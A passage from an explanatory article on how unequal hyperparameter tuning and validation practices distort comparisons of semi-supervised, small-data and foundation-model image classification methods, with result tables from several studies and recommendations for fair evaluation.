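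This inflation produces a false ranking when methods get unequal numbers of trials. If a paper reports the best of ten runs for its own method and one run for an equally good baseline, its method comes out ahead ten times out of eleven. Even comparing the best of 100 trials with the best of 10 gives the method with more trials an advantage of almost one SD.

### Semi-supervised learning against a tuned baseline

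The natural baseline for semi-supervised learning is the same network trained on the labelled images alone. Oliver and colleagues noticed that two papers' baselines differed by about 14 points, although both seemed to use the same network. They reimplemented several semi-supervised methods on one network and gave the methods and the baseline 1,000 tuning trials each. The table shows test error in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The Π-model and Mean Teacher are both forms of consistency regularisation.

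| Method | Source of the result | Labels only | With unlabelled images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | First published result | 34.85 | 12.36 | 22.5 |
| Π-model | Second published result | 13.60 | 11.29 | 2.3 |
| Π-model | Oliver and colleagues | 20.26 | 16.37 | 3.9 |
| Mean Teacher | Published result | 20.66 | 12.31 | 8.4 |
| Mean Teacher | Oliver and colleagues | 20.26 | 15.87 | 4.4 |

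Equal tuning narrowed the lead of semi-supervised learning but did not remove it. The best semi-supervised method reached 13.13% error on CIFAR-10, 7 points lower than the baseline. But a larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% from the 4,000 labels alone. The original small network reached 12.09% after pre-training on ImageNet, or 12.91% without the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. Pre-training on ImageNet did not help convincingly on SVHN, whose digits look little like ImageNet photographs.

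These results are for methods from 2018. Two years later, FixMatch reached an error of 4.31% with the same number of labels. Oliver and colleagues criticised tuning on a validation set larger than the simulated training set, but they did this in their own main comparison, using the standard CIFAR-10 validation set of 5,000 images.

### Ten small-data methods and ordinary cross-entropy

Brigato and colleagues tested ten published methods designed for small datasets against a standard network trained with cross-entropy loss. Their five datasets cover everyday objects, bird species, skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting, with 30 to 80 labelled images per class. The table shows the balanced accuracy of some of the methods, in per cent, averaged over the datasets.

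| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmonic Networks | 74.0 |
| Cross-entropy, tuned | 70.2 |
| OLÉ | 69.8 |
| Distilling Visual Priors | 69.8 |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 64.8 |
| Auxiliary Learning | 59.7 |
| Cross-entropy, default settings | 57.7 |

With default settings, cross-entropy came last, behind all ten specialised methods. Tuning raised it by 12.5 points to second place on average, behind Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from fixed wave patterns. Harmonic Networks beat tuned cross-entropy on every dataset, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Several other methods beat it on individual datasets. OLÉ, which pushes the features of different classes apart, was 4.1 points ahead of tuned cross-entropy on handwriting but 4.2 behind on birds.

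Brigato and colleagues then compared their results with the original papers on similar datasets and networks.

| Method | Dataset | Published lead over cross-entropy | Lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine loss | Birds | +15.7 | −3.9 |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR-10 | +8.2 | −1.3 |
| Auxiliary Learning | Birds | +7.3 | −9.8 |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR-10 | +6.2 | +2.8 |

Most of the change came from the baselines. On the bird dataset, the cosine-loss method scored about 67% in both studies, while cross-entropy rose from 51.9% to 70.8%. The training subsets differed, and Brigato and colleagues used a slightly harder CIFAR-10 test set without duplicates of training images, but neither difference could plausibly explain cross-entropy's rise of almost 20 points.

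Welch's test on the 30 runs showed that all but one of the results below the best on each dataset were significantly worse. The test assumes that the runs are independent, but each group of ten shares its hyperparameters and usually its labelled subset, so small gaps are less certain than the p-values suggest. The best method also depends on the training recipe. After further training on images of twice the width and height, tuned cross-entropy reached 80.6% on the birds and Harmonic Networks 80.5%.

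### Medical images with a fixed tuning budget

Huang and colleagues compared six semi-supervised and seven self-supervised methods with three methods trained only on the labelled images. Their four medical datasets had 400 to 1,660 labelled training images. For each dataset, they gave every method the same amount of time on one GPU, between 25 and 100 hours, and searched its settings at random within that time. They repeated the whole search five times, so their averages account for chance variation in the search as well as in the final training run.

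The table shows the gain in balanced accuracy over the best label-only method, in points, for four of the 13 methods.

| Method | Tissue slides | Kidney cells | Heart ultrasound | Eye photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | +12.4 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +5.7 |
| SimCLR | +11.0 | +5.9 | −7.8 | +1.6 |
| FixMatch | +9.3 | +2.9 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| DINO | +12.6 | +6.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

Unlabelled images helped nearly every method on the tissue slides. On heart ultrasound, 12 of the 13 methods did worse than the best label-only method, perhaps because the unlabelled set includes views outside the labelled classes. MixMatch had the highest median gain and was the only method that never lost more than a point. In the earlier benchmark, where methods were tuned on 23,640 images, MixMatch ranked well below FixMatch.

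Changing the hyperparameters can reverse this ranking. Huang and colleagues also trained each method without a hyperparameter search, using the best settings from another dataset. Balanced accuracy on the eye photographs changed as follows.

| Method | Tuned on the eye photographs | Settings from kidney cells | Settings from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 77.1 | 61.8 | Training failed |
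| SimCLR | 73.0 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| BYOL | 72.4 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 68.2 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| DINO | 67.6 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| FlexMatch | 67.2 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| FixMatch | 66.9 | 66.3 | 65.5 |

MixMatch fell from first to last with either set of borrowed settings, and FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with a separate confidence threshold for each class, rose from sixth to first. Borrowing settings requires no validation set, so those runs trained on 1,200 labelled images instead of 600. The extra labels may explain part of FlexMatch's gain, but they make MixMatch's fall more striking. Huang and colleagues recommend tuning because borrowed settings sometimes worked well and sometimes failed badly.

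All five repeats used the same labelled images, so small differences in the first table could change with another draw.

### Pre-trained networks with few labels

Semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch were designed for networks that start from random weights. *When Semi-Supervised Learning Meets Transfer Learning* (2018) found that semi-supervised methods improve less on label-only training when the network is pre-trained, though the gain is larger if the pre-training images differ from the task's images. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested semi-supervised methods on two large pre-trained transformers, CLIP and DINOv2.

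They chose six datasets on which a linear probe did badly, because on CIFAR-10 a probe of DINOv2's features already reached 91.7%. The tasks were recognising textures, scenes and land use in satellite images, grading eye disease, counting objects in computer-generated images, and estimating distances in driving scenes. Each task had two label counts, ranging from one and two images per class for the satellite images to 40 and 80 for eye disease. The driving task had 20 or 40 labelled images in total.

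When labels are few, little can be spared for validation, so Zhang and colleagues tuned without labelled validation data. They trained a model with each combination of settings, ran it on held-out unlabelled images, and ranked the models by seven criteria. Four of these measure how well the predicted classes match clusters in the network's features, and another gives higher scores to predictions that are both confident and varied. They chose the combination with the best average rank.

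They also tested LoRA, which adds small matrices, and AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable modules. Both update only a small part of the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and label count. SoftMatch, which gives less weight to uncertain predictions, was the best of the four existing semi-supervised methods in every row.

| Network and fine-tuning | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | V-PET |
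|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.5 |

Fine-tuning on only the labelled data beat the existing semi-supervised methods in 13 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight with DINOv2. Updating all the weights gave lower averages, but label-only fine-tuning was still ahead of all four semi-supervised methods.

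The methods shared a single protocol but were not tuned equally. The appendix lists three learning rates for the semi-supervised methods with LoRA, but 24 combinations for label-only fine-tuning, made from the same three rates and two options each for augmentation, matrix size and a form of regularisation. The semi-supervised methods also kept the default values of their own settings, such as confidence thresholds, from papers that mostly trained networks from scratch. Better tuning might have narrowed or reversed some of the gaps.

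The seven criteria also choose less accurate settings than a perfect search would. The appendix shows this by choosing settings by test accuracy, which no real project could do. For CLIP with LoRA, this raises the label-only average from 55.7% to 60.1% and SoftMatch's from 59.7% to 61.3%, so SoftMatch's lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.2. Part of the gap between two methods in this table therefore reflects how well the criteria happened to suit each one.

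V-PET is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in response. It works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled images, once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, which gives four models.
2. Let each model assign one class to every unlabelled image.
3. Average the four votes, so that an image may count as three quarters one class and one quarter another.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of one pre-trained network on these averaged labels.

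It keeps every prediction, however uncertain, so it needs no confidence threshold. Averaging votes instead of probabilities stops a model with very confident predictions from dominating.

V-PET beat label-only fine-tuning by 4.8 to 9.9 points on average and in 41 of the 48 comparisons. Its average lead over SoftMatch ranged from 0.8 points, for CLIP with LoRA, to 13.0. The 0.8-point lead is not evidence of a difference, because SoftMatch won four of the 12 CLIP with LoRA settings, two of them by more than 12 points. V-PET also uses both pre-trained networks, while its competitors use one. A version restricted to a single network averaged 56.7% to 59.7%. It beat label-only fine-tuning every time but trailed SoftMatch by 0.4 points for CLIP with LoRA. The results table has no SDs, which is a serious gap because some settings have only one or two labels per class.

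Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, reached a similar conclusion with networks pre-trained on images and text. Given the same number of labels, these networks beat semi-supervised methods in nearly all cases. The exceptions were images with low resolution or no clear semantic content.

### Equal budgets, counted labels and all the runs

A fair comparison gives every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget. Oliver and colleagues equalised the number of trials, while Huang and colleagues equalised the hours, arguing that training speed differs widely between methods. Equalising hours instead of trials shifts the advantage from slow methods to fast ones, so a paper should say which it used and how many trials each method completed. The search spaces need comparable care, because a method with five settings usually needs more trials than one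 with two, and a baseline with only a learning rate to vary has little chance to improve.

Validation labels should count toward the label budget, so a study that claims to use 1% of ImageNet's labels should train and tune within the same 12,811 images. Holding out a fifth of them would leave about 2,560 for validation, enough to measure an accuracy of 60% with a standard error of about 1 point. Retraining on all 12,811 images with the chosen settings then uses the held-out fifth for training, but leaves no validation images for deciding when to stop. Huang and colleagues saw test accuracy differ by more than 5 points between neighbouring epochs. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, gives a less noisy score but multiplies the computing time by the number of parts.

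Researchers should then fix the settings before looking at the test set, and use new seeds for the final runs. Repeating the search on each labelled subset, as Brigato and colleagues did on four of their five datasets, includes the variance from hyperparameter choice in the reported spread. The paper should report the mean of all the final runs rather than the best one, along with the individual scores. Publishing the scores of the search trials as well lets readers see how much a method depends on its settings. Huang and colleagues plot test accuracy against the hours spent tuning, so a laboratory with only five hours for tuning can check which method was ahead at that point.
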